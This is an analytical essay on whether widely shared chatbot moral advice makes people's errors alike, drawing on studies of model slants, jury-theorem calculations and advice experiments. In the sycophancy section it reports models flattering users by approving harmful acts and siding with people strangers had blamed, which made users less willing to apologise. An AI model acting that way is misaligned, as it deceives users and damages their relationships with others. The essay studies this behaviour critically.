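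The pattern is also not clearly an error. Someone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it could refuse both to order the deer's death and to stop a friend who is about to kill it. Lee and colleagues say their measure doesn't imply that acting is better than not acting. But a slant can make people's verdicts more alike even if it isn't a mistake, and if it is one, users of most of these models will tend to make the same mistake.

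To find out where the slant comes from, Cheung and colleagues also compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the original model, trained only on text; the version tuned to be a chatbot; and Centaur, which other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong omission bias. This counts against the idea that models merely reproduce people's existing mistakes, at least for this slant. Other companies also tune their models with people's ratings of what makes a good answer, which could explain why their models lean the same way. But the comparison covers only one family of models.

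The same studies found that models also had a separate tendency to answer no, which people didn't share. Cheung and colleagues found it in every model they tested except GPT-4o. This tendency pushes users in the same direction only if they phrase their questions in similar ways. A model that answers no to both "Should I tell her?" and "Should I keep this from her?" gives opposite advice.

AI advice can be slanted by what it leaves out. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* reports tests from May 2026 by a consortium of researchers from four American universities, all with religious roots. The researchers asked 1,125 US adults whether they would expect religion to come up in answers to various personal and ethical questions, and compared those expectations with what models wrote.

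| Topic | People expected religion to come up | Models mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |

This part of the results covers 14 models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. David Wingate of Brigham Young University said models encourage people to talk to parents, teachers, friends and therapists, but not to pastors, rabbis or imams.

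The comparison is a little unfair because it measures the models against what people expect in an answer, rather than what a friend or columnist would write. Human advisers given the same questions might also have mentioned religion less than 45% of the time. But the low rate across several companies' models is informative whatever the right rate is. Ruth and Omar both went wrong because the chatbot gave a promise almost no weight, and neither of them noticed. Many people could come to overlook religious considerations in the same way.

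The consortium also asked about religious conversion. Every model tested steered people towards some beliefs and away from others, and the models seem to lean the same way, in favour of Catholicism, Baha'i and Sikhism and against Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models on ethical dilemmas, over 50,400 trials. All nine favoured some groups of people over others, but which groups they favoured differed with the type of model and the dilemma. Users of different models would then pick up different prejudices, which is bad for them individually but leaves room for them to correct one another.

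### Advice that sides with the user

A current model comes closest to giving everyone the same advice on questions in which the user has no stake, though rewording a question sometimes changes the answer. But people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel are usually involved in it and tell their own side. In these cases, sycophancy, or flattering the user, could affect the advice more than any slant the models share.

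*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, on 11,587 prompts and measured how often they explicitly approved of what a user had done or planned. The main result was that models did so 49% more often than humans. On everyday requests for advice, human answers approved 39% of the time. The researchers report that the models' rate was 48% higher, which seems to mean percentage points, since their chart gives each model's difference from that 39%. On statements that described harmful acts, such as forging a signature, models approved 47% of the time.

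The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on who was at fault. The voters had blamed the writer in all 2,000 posts, but the models cleared the writer in 51% of them. A coin toss would clear the writer in 50% of cases, so by itself this figure shows only that the models' verdicts differ from the voters'. The everyday requests are better evidence of flattery, because the researchers hadn't picked them for the answer that humans gave.

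This approval is hard to reconcile with the tendency to answer "no" that Cheung and colleagues found, because a model that answers "no" to most proposals should discourage users. The most likely explanation is that the studies used different formats. Cheung and colleagues mostly asked models to choose between fixed options, while Cheng and colleagues let them reply freely to someone's own account, which is closer to what users see.

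Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans on how flattery affects people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts in which Reddit voters had blamed the person asking. Each participant read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot set up to approve or disapprove. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

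| Experiment | Participants | Difference in feeling in the right | Difference in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to an AI or a human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These differences are between people who read approval and people who read disapproval. They were smaller when the conflict was real, as one would expect from people who knew the other person and had already formed a view. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had read disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval. Neither the tone of the reply nor the label "AI" detectably changed the effect on judgment, although people rated replies as better when they thought a human had written them.

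None of the experiments included a neutral reply, so it's unclear how much of each difference came from flattery. Some or all of the difference could have come from the disapproving replies, which may have made people humbler than they would have been alone. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so a neutral comparison is hard to design. A group that got no reply would have avoided this problem.

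Participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to return to that adviser. Companies tune models partly on ratings like these, so ordinary training may reward flattery. Such training also seems to have produced Llama's bias towards inaction.

Flattery doesn't make people's verdicts converge. Suppose two sisters fall out over who should look after their mother, and each asks a flattering chatbot which of them was at fault. It tells each sister that the other was. Because they get opposite advice on this question, *r* is −1 and they end up at least as far apart as they began, so the chatbot has done no harm as measured by correlated error.

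But disagreement is useful only if people are willing to learn from it. In the earlier example, two friends each misjudged 20 cases in 100, and in 32 of those cases only one of them was wrong. If talking corrects half of those 32 mistakes, 24 of their 40 combined mistakes remain. If flattery makes both friends so sure of themselves that talking corrects only a quarter, 32 remain, even though their original errors were no more correlated than before.

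The experiments give some reason to expect this. People who read approving replies felt more in the right and were less willing to make the first move. Those replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Participants often described flattering models as "objective" or "fair", and those who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected. In a dispute between two sisters, for example, one can dismiss the other's objection by saying she has already asked someone neutral.

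Flattery also doesn't correct mistakes that people already share. If most people in a town see nothing wrong with reading a partner's private messages, a flattering chatbot will tell most of them that they are right. An outsider who compared their conversations would find nearly the same verdict in each and might conclude that the chatbot had spread that view, even though it would have agreed with the few dissenters too.

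## What does a group lose when its members take the same advice?

A group can judge better than any of its members because their mistakes partly cancel out. If seven people on a committee of eleven see that a promise should be kept, the majority vote is right even though the other four are wrong. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out conditions under which this happens in 1785. Shared advice undermines one of those conditions, the independence of members' judgments, and a simple model shows how much less accurate the group can become.

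### How errors cancel

The Condorcet jury theorem concerns a yes-or-no question that has a right answer. Each person is right with the same probability *c*, which is more than one half, and the judgments are independent. The group adopts the majority's answer. For an odd number of people *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] × *c*^*k* × (1 − *c*)^(*n* − *k*)

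where the sum runs over every majority, from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 up to *k* = *n*. The powers of *c* and 1 − *c* give the probability that *k* particular people are right and everyone else is wrong. The fraction in square brackets counts the ways to choose those *k* people.

With three people and *c* = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, slightly higher than the 0.6 for one person alone. With 11 people this rises to about 0.75, and with 1,001 it is almost 1.

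The large group does so well because luck evens out. Of 1,001 people, about 601 will be right on an average question, and that number typically varies by only about 15 from one question to the next. The majority would be wrong only if that number fell by about 100.

The philosopher David Estlund points out in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (1994) that the calculation assumes independence when it multiplies the probabilities. If the second person always copied the first, the probability that both are right would be 0.6, not 0.36, and asking the second person would add nothing.

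### One adviser for everyone

Now give everyone the same adviser, who is right with probability *q*. On each question, the adoption share *a* follows the adviser and the rest judge for themselves. The probability that any one person is right then depends on the adviser:

when the adviser is right: *a* + (1 − *a*) × *c*

when the adviser is wrong: (1 − *a*) × *c*

Suppose each person is right with probability *c* = 0.6 without advice, and the adviser is right with probability *q* = 0.8. Both values are invented. The adoption share, *a* = 0.38, comes from the first footbridge experiment. Each person is then right with probability 0.752 when the adviser is right and 0.372 when the adviser is wrong. The average is 0.8 × 0.752 + 0.2 × 0.372 = 0.676, so the advice raises individual accuracy from 60% to about 68%.

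The table shows how often a majority is right. In the last column, each person has a separate adviser who is also right 80% of the time, and the advisers make errors independently of one another.

| Group size | No adviser | One shared adviser | Separate advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 21 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.80 | over 0.99 |
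| 1,001 | over 0.99 | 0.80 | over 0.99 |

With these numbers, shared advice makes a group more accurate at every size up to 19 people and less accurate from 21 upwards. A committee of 11 is right about 6 percentage points more often, while a crowd of 1,001 goes from almost never being wrong to being wrong one time in five.

When the adviser is wrong, only about 372 of the 1,001 people are right, so the majority is wrong too, and adding more people makes that outcome more certain. A small group has less to lose because it is less reliable to begin with, and its majority is sometimes right by luck even when the adviser is wrong. With 11 people, this happens on 19% of the questions the adviser gets wrong.

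Comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of sharing an adviser, because the individuals in both are equally accurate and follow advice equally often. A group of 11 people with one shared adviser scores 8 points lower than a group with separate advisers, but still higher than a group with none.

But separate advisers only help if they make different mistakes, and chatbots from different companies share some of their slants. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) apply the jury theorem to someone who puts the same question to several AI advisers, in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. They warn that advisers with similar errors can be unanimously wrong more often than independent ones. Their list of research on the reliability of collective judgments includes work on "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers depend on the same algorithm.

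### The threshold

A large majority can overrule a wrong adviser only if each person is still right more often than not, so that (1 − *a*) × *c* is above one half. Rearranged, the condition is

*a* < 1 − 1/(2*c*)

The limit is 0.09 at *c* = 0.55, about 0.17 at *c* = 0.6, 0.29 at *c* = 0.7 and 0.375 at *c* = 0.8. Even people who never err on their own can't outvote a wrong adviser once more than half of them follow it.

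With an adoption share of 38%, people need to be right more than about 81% of the time unaided for the group to overrule a wrong chatbot. With a share of about 10%, as in Wolff's experiments with advice before the verdict, 56% is enough. The experiments conflict on the adoption share, which determines whether almost any competent crowd could overrule a wrong chatbot or only a very good one could.

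Even a group just inside the threshold can often be wrong. If *c* = 0.6 and 15% of people follow the adviser, each person is right 51% of the time when the adviser is wrong. A majority of 1,001 people would then be right on only about 74% of those questions. The threshold describes what happens as a group grows without limit, and a group near it may have to be enormous before its majority is reliably right.

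The threshold doesn't depend on the adviser's accuracy, *q*, which determines how often the group faces wrong advice but not whether the group can overrule it. It also doesn't depend on how often people follow right advice. Suppose they adopt right advice with probability *a*₁ and wrong advice with probability *a*₂. When the adviser is right, adopting its verdict can only raise a person's accuracy above *c*, so the majority in a large group will be right whatever *a*₁ is. When the adviser is wrong, each person is right with probability (1 − *a*₂) × *c*, so the threshold applies only to *a*₂.

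Suppose people who are right 60% of the time on their own adopt 60% of the adviser's right verdicts but only 10% of its wrong ones. Overall they adopt half of its verdicts, compared with 38% in the first example. Each person is now right 78% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right on more than 99% of questions, including nearly all of those that the adviser gets wrong. So a high adoption share doesn't by itself show that advice is harming the group's judgment. An experiment that assigns advice on a disputed dilemma can measure *a*, but researchers can't split it into *a*₁ and *a*₂ without deciding which advice was wrong.

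Likewise, *c* should be people's accuracy on the questions that the adviser gets wrong, which may be harder for people too. If people are right 60% of the time overall but only 45% of the time on those questions, the majority of a large group would have been wrong on them even without the advice, so the advice didn't stop the group from correcting an error.

The model also assumes that everyone hears the same verdict. When a chatbot's answer depends on how the question is worded, some users will get the right verdict. In the first example, a large majority stays right if at least 34% of users do.

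### What earlier work on voting adds

Political theorists and mathematicians studied this problem long before chatbots, mostly with party leaders and newspapers in mind. Estlund describes a model by Owen in which voters follow an opinion leader in a fraction *a* of cases and vote independently in the rest. Owen's model differs from the one above mainly in that the leader is no more accurate than anyone else. Owen's result, subtitled "Think for Yourself, John", is that group accuracy can fall drastically.

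Estlund argues that people who follow a better leader can become more accurate without harming the group. How accurate they become depends on how they choose when to follow. In one of his examples, a voter sides with the *New York Times* editorials on 7 questions out of 10. If her 3 disagreements might as well be random, Estlund calls this blind partial deference. If the paper is right 70% of the time, a voter who defers blindly in this way is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A voter who can tell where the paper is likely to be wrong will do better, because she will disagree with it mostly when it is wrong.

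The difference between blind and selective following matches the difference between *a*₁ and *a*₂. But Estlund also makes the stronger claim that voters can defer to a leader and still have unrelated errors. In one of his examples, the leader is right 80% of the time and two voters are each right 60% of the time. Each voter is right more often when the leader is right (62.5%) than when the leader is wrong (50%). Yet both voters are right on 36% of questions, exactly the rate expected if their errors were unrelated (0.6 × 0.6).

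The figures work out only because, when the leader is wrong, the voters tend to be right on different occasions. On these questions, the first voter is right 50% of the time overall, but only 47.5% of the time when the second voter is right. Estlund says that the two are also independent on these questions, but this is inconsistent with his own numbers. The mistake matters for large groups because a thousand people can't all tend to be right on different occasions from one another by more than a trivial amount, even though two people can. If most members of a large group are less accurate when the leader is wrong, their errors will therefore be correlated.

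Estlund's practical advice still holds, because a majority can be reliable when its members' errors are correlated, as long as they are right more often than not even when the adviser is wrong. People who follow the adviser selectively can meet that condition while losing some independence, as those who adopted half of its verdicts did.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, explain more generally how common influences undermine the independence that the theorem assumes. Their example is a court where sunny weather makes every juror more lenient. The jurors never influence one another, yet if one votes "innocent", another is more likely to do the same, because the first vote is a sign of a sunny day. Shared evidence, and anything else that affects more than one person, can link votes in the same way.

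Dietrich and Spiekermann restore independence by looking at one set of circumstances at a time. Once the weather, the evidence and every other common influence are fixed, one person's error no longer makes another's more likely. But in some circumstances most people will be wrong. If a pregnancy test gives a false negative, a whole team of doctors who rely on it will probably give the wrong answer, and a larger team would do no better. Dietrich and Spiekermann call such problems hard and the others easy. In their version of the theorem, as a group grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the share of easy problems.

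That result explains the 0.80 in the table. The example assumed that people are right 60% of the time on every question, so all the questions were easy at first. When people followed a shared adviser, the fifth of the questions that it gets wrong became hard.

In a companion paper, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) conclude that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". The shared adviser example fits the first half of that conclusion but not quite the second, since accuracy peaks at about 0.82 in a group of 19 and then falls to 0.80. This happens because the example breaks a condition they set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), which is that people's accuracy must exceed one half by any given margin at least as often as it falls short by that margin. With the shared adviser, people are 12.8 points below one half on a fifth of questions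 and never exactly 12.8 points above it.

Other researchers measure dependence with a single number, the correlation between pairs of votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Krishna Ladha for a model of this kind and for theorems showing that majority decisions improve as votes become more independent. In the example, the correlation between two people's errors is about 0.11, which most people would call weak, but it is enough to hold a crowd of any size at about 80%.

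How much accuracy a group loses depends on more than the correlation between its members' votes. Kaniovski (2008) proves that positive correlation lowers a jury's accuracy in one model, but also finds a family of cases in which correlation has no effect. In his first model, enlarging a jury with correlated votes can lower its accuracy up to a certain size and raise it beyond that. With the shared adviser, enlarging the group raises accuracy up to 19 people and then lowers it slightly. To predict the loss, researchers need to know what causes members to err together, and especially whether one source can mislead more than half of them at once.

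A better adviser can leave a large group worse off. *Are good leaders truly good? (2023)*, an article in the philosophy journal *Analysis*, argues that the jury theorem can fail when an opinion leader is reliable. This could happen because people follow reliable advisers more often. Suppose that 10% of people follow an adviser who is right 65% of the time, and that everyone else is right 60% of the time. A majority of 1,001 people will be right on about 99.8% of questions. If they switch to an adviser who is right 95% of the time and 40% of them follow it, the majority will be right on only 95%. People are more accurate on average, but so many follow the adviser that when it is wrong, the majority is wrong too.

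### If moral questions have no correct answers

Everything so far assumes that a verdict can be right or wrong. Someone who thinks moral judgments only express feelings will say that *c* and *q* refer to nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that jury theorems depend on there being correct answers, and that it is controversial whether moral questions have them.

The theorem can apply even if no moral facts exist apart from human practices. Suppose an act is wrong because it breaks standards that a society has already worked out for itself. A committee can still misapply those standards, and its members can make the same mistake. But the theorem rules out the view that the group's own decision settles the matter. If whatever a committee concludes after a fair discussion is right by definition, the committee can't be wrong, and nobody can improve its accuracy.

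Moral judgments also depend on ordinary facts. Whether Ruth should break her promise to Lena depends partly on how badly the rest of the team would suffer if Lena left without warning. If a chatbot exaggerates that harm to everyone who asks a similar question, its users will share a factual mistake, whatever the truth about morality.

The model is harder to apply to people with different values. Each of them can still be misled, but there may be no single answer for a majority to find.

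The objection does limit where the 38% adoption share applies, because that figure comes from a dilemma with no agreed answer. The accuracy calculation covers questions that have a standard people would accept on reflection, or that centre on a factual error. It assumes that people follow advice on those questions about as readily as they did on the dilemma.

### If people were never independent

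Friends, neighbours and colleagues grow up with many of the same stories, laws and prejudices, so their judgments were never as independent as those of the 1,001 people in Condorcet's model. Comparing a chatbot's users with that imagined group therefore exaggerates what they have lost. This objection weakens the model more than the first one does.

Suppose that people in a large town are still right 60% of the time on average, but their accuracy varies by question. On 75 of 100 questions, each person has a 70% chance of being right. On the other 25, the town's traditions mislead people, and each person has a 30% chance of being right. Without any advice, the majority is right on about 75 questions instead of nearly all 100.

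Suppose 38% of the town now follows an adviser who is right on 80 questions. Wrong advice on the first kind of question lowers each person's accuracy from 0.7 to about 0.43, so the majority gets the question wrong. Right advice on the second kind raises each person's accuracy from 0.3 to about 0.57, so the majority gets it right. The town is therefore right exactly when the adviser is, on 80 questions instead of 75. Shared advice has improved the judgment of even a very large group, although the average accuracy and the share of people following the advice are the same as in the earlier example, where it did so much harm.

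The best reply is that different towns have different traditions. If a second town is also wrong about 25 questions in 100, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first town's, the two will be wrong together on about 6. On about 38 others only one town will be wrong, so a traveller, an immigrant or a foreign book could reveal the mistake. If both towns follow the same adviser and it gives them the same answers, each is wrong on 20 questions instead of 25, but they are the same 20, so neither town can learn of its mistakes from the other.

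The strength of the reply depends on how often societies learn from one another's moral views, which no formula can determine. The reply is also weaker if most societies already make the same mistakes, because there was then little disagreement to lose, and an adviser that breaks with tradition could add some.

The argument now depends only on how the adviser's accuracy compares with the group's actual accuracy before the advice. In a society whose members share many errors, an adviser can improve on that accuracy without being nearly perfect. The calculated fall from almost 100% to 80% is a worst case.

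### If nobody votes on the answer

Few people settle moral questions by majority vote. Ruth doesn't poll her friends about her promise, and cruelty would still be wrong if a majority approved of it. Some groups, such as juries, parliaments and hospital ethics committees, do vote on questions with a moral side, but most moral disagreements are never put to a vote.

In the theorem, though, agreement is evidence that an answer is right, not what makes it right. People also treat agreement as evidence when they aren't voting. Someone who hears the same verdict from several friends usually becomes more confident in it. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that independence matters for understanding how discussion affects opinions, whether or not a vote follows.

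When people share an adviser, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose 11 people all reach the same verdict. If each is right 60% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the odds that they are right are about 86 to 1. In the example with the shared adviser, each person is right 68% of the time, but the odds are only 29 to 1. An outsider who knew how accurate these people were but assumed that their errors were unrelated would put the odds at roughly 3,300 to 1. Sasahara and colleagues observe that a unanimous panel looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

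The objection is right that the threshold comes from majority rule, and conversations need not follow that rule. In a group that talks things through, one person with a good argument may be enough to lead the others to the right answer, and the loss then looks quite different. The table shows how often at least one member of a group is right on the questions that the adviser gets wrong, again with *c* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.38.

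| Group size | No advice | Shared adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 61% |
| 3 | 94% | 75% |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 99.4% |

Taking the same advice lowers the chance that someone in a group sees a mistake, and it does so most for two friends. If a person's only check on a chatbot is one friend who uses it too, the chance that neither sees the mistake rises from 16% to 39%. A group of 11 almost always still has somebody who sees it. In voting, by contrast, large groups lose the most.

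In the group of 11, about four people will be right when the adviser is wrong, compared with six or seven if nobody had taken advice. To correct the group, those four must speak up and persuade a majority whose members may each believe they reached their view alone. Whether they succeed depends on how well they argue and how willing the others are to listen, so finding out requires observing real groups.

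## Do people who consult AI still correct its errors?

A group can recover from an adviser's mistake only if some of its members reject the bad advice and say so. We can't tell from the footbridge experiments how many people reject bad advice, because philosophers disagree about which advice was bad. But if the dilemma has one right answer, some participants must have followed bad advice.

In the first experiment, some participants read advice from ChatGPT in favor of pushing the man, and others read advice against it. If pushing him is wrong, 63% of those who read the bad advice reached the wrong verdict, compared with 25% of those who read the good advice. If pushing him is right, the figures are 75% and 37%. Either way, the wrong verdict was 38 points more common after bad advice.

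Neither piece of advice was obviously bad, though. Someone who accepts a reasonable argument for the push could still reject advice from a source she distrusts, or advice to do something she knows is wrong.

### Advice from a suspect source

In *Zombies in the Loop?*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) gave people good reason to distrust an adviser. In March 2021, before ChatGPT existed, they asked US residents to imagine choosing between a friend and a stranger. In one version, a recruiter had to hire either a friend or a stranger who seemed better suited to the job. In the others, a prosecutor chose which of two suspicious firms to raid, and a health official chose who got the next place on a kidney waiting list. The adviser said either that favouring the friend was acceptable or that it was unacceptable.

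The advice had the same wording under every description of the adviser. The table covers the 1,593 participants who passed a comprehension check.

| Adviser | Favoured the friend when told it was acceptable | Favoured the friend when told it was unacceptable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial person | 43% | 23% | 20 points |
| Algorithm imitating impartial people | 34% | 20% | 14 points |
| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 32% | 21% | 11 points |
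| Algorithm imitating convicted criminals | 36% | 15% | 21 points |
| Convicted criminal | 27% | 28% | −1 point |

People ignored the convict, but they followed the algorithm that imitated convicts about as much as an impartial person. They seem to have considered the human adviser's background but not the algorithm's. Krügel and colleagues suggest that here too people welcome a way to avoid a hard choice, and so may assume that an algorithm is trustworthy. Some participants may also not have realised that an algorithm trained on criminals' judgments would tend to repeat them.

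The researchers recruited the people advised by the convict after those advised by the algorithm, so participants weren't randomly assigned to an adviser. The convict's group contained many more men, for example. Adjusting for sex, age and attitudes to AI barely changed the result, so differences between the groups probably don't explain it.

A bigger limitation is that a bad source can give good advice. Most people would agree with a convict who says you shouldn't hire a friend over a better candidate. So the experiment shows that people overlook warning signs about a machine, but it doesn't show that they accept plainly bad advice from it.

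### Advice to lie for money

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (*Corrupted by Algorithms?*, 2023) tested advice that was itself bad. They asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result, and paid one in ten of them £0.50 for each point reported. Nobody could check an individual report, but honest reports would average 3.5, so a higher average shows that some people lied.

Most participants first read a short piece of advice that encouraged either honesty or lying. Other people had written some of the advice, and the researchers used it to train GPT-J, an open-source language model, to write more.

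The AI's advice to lie raised the average report from 3.98 without advice to 4.59, while its advice to be honest left the average practically unchanged at 4.00. Human advice gave nearly identical results (4.58 and 3.92). Telling people that an AI had written the advice to lie made no difference (4.61).

Most people did not follow the bad advice fully. After the AI encouraged lying, 32% reported rolling a six, which paid the most, compared with 21% of those who got no advice and the 17% expected if everyone reported honestly. But the bad advice changed behaviour and the good advice did not. To protect a group from the AI's errors, people would need to do the opposite, following good advice and ignoring bad advice.

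The money probably explains much of this asymmetry. Participants had a financial reason to lie, and the advice may have given them an excuse. Among those who knew who had written their advice, participants encouraged to lie later rated lying as more justifiable than those encouraged to be honest did (41 against 28 on a scale from 0 to 100). However, they gave these ratings after reporting their roll, so some may have been justifying what they had just done. The lie was also small and took money from a research budget, and people might resist advice to cheat a friend.

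A user in a quarrel has a similar reason to welcome bad advice, because if a chatbot tells her she did nothing wrong, she doesn't have to apologize. Sycophantic chatbots give this kind of advice, which people have the least motive to question.

People also failed to correct an algorithm when they could have. *Algorithms as partners in crime* (2023), by the team behind the footbridge experiments, used a game in which one player requests part of a pot of 10 and another player gets the rest. An algorithm also makes a request, and the smaller request counts. A player who moves after a greedy algorithm can therefore protect the other player by asking for less, but people took advantage of the algorithm's bad decisions instead.

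*AI-Powered Moral Advisors* (Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel, 2023), a presentation of this work, calls the "human in the loop", a person who oversees a machine's decisions, "a placebo rather than a panacea". That conclusion is too sweeping for this game. The player kept the money that a correction would have given away, so the game shows that people may be unwilling to correct an error, but it doesn't show that they can't see one.

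### When people compare answers

Comparing answers might help people catch mistakes even if each of them is easily swayed, but it can also fail, as an experiment without AI shows. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), 144 people estimated answers to factual questions over five rounds. Between rounds, some participants saw the average of the others' estimates, some saw all of the estimates, and a control group saw neither.

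Lorenz and colleagues found that when participants saw other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the group's collective error didn't shrink. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates. Suppose a town has 40,000 inhabitants, and people's guesses at first run from 20,000 to 90,000. If the guesses then narrow to between 38,000 and 70,000, an outsider would reasonably look for the truth around the middle and miss it. The participants also became more confident without becoming more accurate.

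That confidence could also make chatbot users less likely to correct errors, since friends who have read the same advice will often agree. But the participants in this experiment exchanged only numbers. Friends discussing a promise can also give reasons, and one of them may mention something the others missed.

The evidence on comparing answers with other people is also mixed, and doing so is not always harmful. A later paper, *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, cites several studies in which social influence made groups or individuals more accurate, and others in which it led to herding.

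### Forecasts before and after ChatGPT

Researchers can look for shared errors outside the laboratory by studying forecasts, which they can eventually check against what happened. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) used questions from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Spiro examined whether different companies' models make the same errors, and whether human forecasters have begun to make them too.

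Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the answers to 568 questions that had already been settled. He defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that didn't as 0. The correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with an average of 0.77. When he dropped the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training, the average was 0.78. Spiro concludes that the three models are effectively one forecaster with some noise.

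The figure of 0.77 is much weaker evidence that the models are alike than it appears, because their errors are all measured against the same outcomes. Every forecast below 100% is too low if the event happens, and every forecast above 0% is too high if it doesn't, so two forecasters will tend to err in the same direction even if they have nothing in common.

Suppose two people forecast by drawing random numbers between 0 and 1, and half the events happen. Their forecasts are unrelated, but the correlation between their errors is

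variance of outcomes / (variance of outcomes + variance of forecasts) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75

Two random number generators' errors would thus be almost as correlated as the three models' errors. Forecasters with some skill would usually show less of this built-in correlation, so part of the 0.77 may reflect real similarity between the models, but the paper doesn't separate that from the built-in part. Counting only whether each forecast fell on the right side of 50% would make the random forecasters' errors uncorrelated.

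Spiro also compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research reported for human forecasters. That comparison is fair only if the earlier research used yes-or-no outcomes and measured errors in the same way.

To see whether people had picked up the models' errors, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. He compared the Metaculus community's last forecast before that month with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The community's forecasts did move towards the models' (a correlation of 0.20), but both could simply have been moving towards the truth as news came in. Spiro therefore estimated how strongly each pulled on the community:

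change in forecast = constant + *b*₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + *b*₂ × (models' forecast − earlier forecast)

The pull of the models, *b*₂, was 0.023, which is not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.36). If the community started at 30% and the models were at 60%, this pull would move the community 0.7 points towards the models. The margin of error runs from 0.8 points away from the models to 2.2 points towards them.

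This is weak evidence that people stayed independent. If the true pull was 0.023, a study of this size had only a 23% chance of detecting it. Spiro's own figures imply that a study would need roughly 1,300 questions to have an 80% chance, though he suggests that about 500 would be enough.

The timing is also a problem. The three models Spiro used came out after February 2023, so no forecaster could have consulted them by then. The test can detect influence only if early ChatGPT gave similar forecasts and enough forecasters had started using it within three months to move the community's median.

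Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to the models. Their average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model. People who are much better than an adviser can safely ignore it, but someone asking for help with a family quarrel may not feel that their own judgment is much better than the AI's.

In his last test, Spiro compared how far people and models overestimated the chance of events in five subject areas, such as health and technology. Before ChatGPT's release, the human pattern closely matched the models' (a correlation of 0.87), but afterwards it did not (−0.28). Spiro infers that the models learned their biases from people, and that the main danger is that they confirm errors people already make, rather than introduce new ones.

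That account is plausible, but five subject areas are too few to establish it, and the change in the correlation could easily be due to chance. The shared outcomes are a problem here too, because if most predictions about technology in a period fail to come true, people and models will both look too optimistic about technology. About three-quarters of the questions predate ChatGPT, so the models' overall pattern probably depended mostly on the same events as the earlier human pattern. That alone could make the earlier match closer.

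### A case where AI made errors less alike

Shared advice doesn't always make people's errors more alike. In *Tool and tutor?* (2025), He, Li and colleagues taught 336 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital to recognise lung cancer on CT scans. Each trainee then diagnosed the same 30 cases, half of them malignant. The researchers randomly assigned trainees to have AI help during training, diagnosis, both or neither. The AI marked the suspicious spot and estimated the probability of cancer. It was correct on 25 of the 30 cases.

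The researchers then grouped the trainees into simulated committees of three that decided by majority vote. They compared the committees' accuracy with the accuracy expected if the members' errors had been unrelated.

| AI assistance | One person right | Majority right | Majority right if errors were unrelated | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 points |
| Training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 points |
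| Diagnoses only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 points |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 points |

When AI help was available only during the diagnoses, the majority's accuracy rose by 12 points, compared with 8 points for individuals. The shortfall also more than halved, so the members' remaining errors had become less alike even though they all had the same adviser.

He and colleagues also counted how many of the other 83 people in the group had made each of a trainee's mistakes. The average fell from 47 without AI to 26 with AI help during the diagnoses. Part of that drop is automatic, because people who make fewer mistakes will share fewer. If mistakes had fallen at random across the scans, the averages would have been about 27 without AI and 20 with it. Without AI, the trainees therefore shared about 76% more mistakes than chance would produce, compared with about 26% more with AI.

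One likely reason is that the unaided trainees weren't independent to begin with. They had attended the same lecture and tended to misread the same scans. The AI also got most of the scans right, and trainees who had its help only during the diagnoses disagreed with it more often when it was wrong (67% of cases) than when it was right (23%). Because most of them were still right when the AI was wrong, a majority vote could usually correct its errors.

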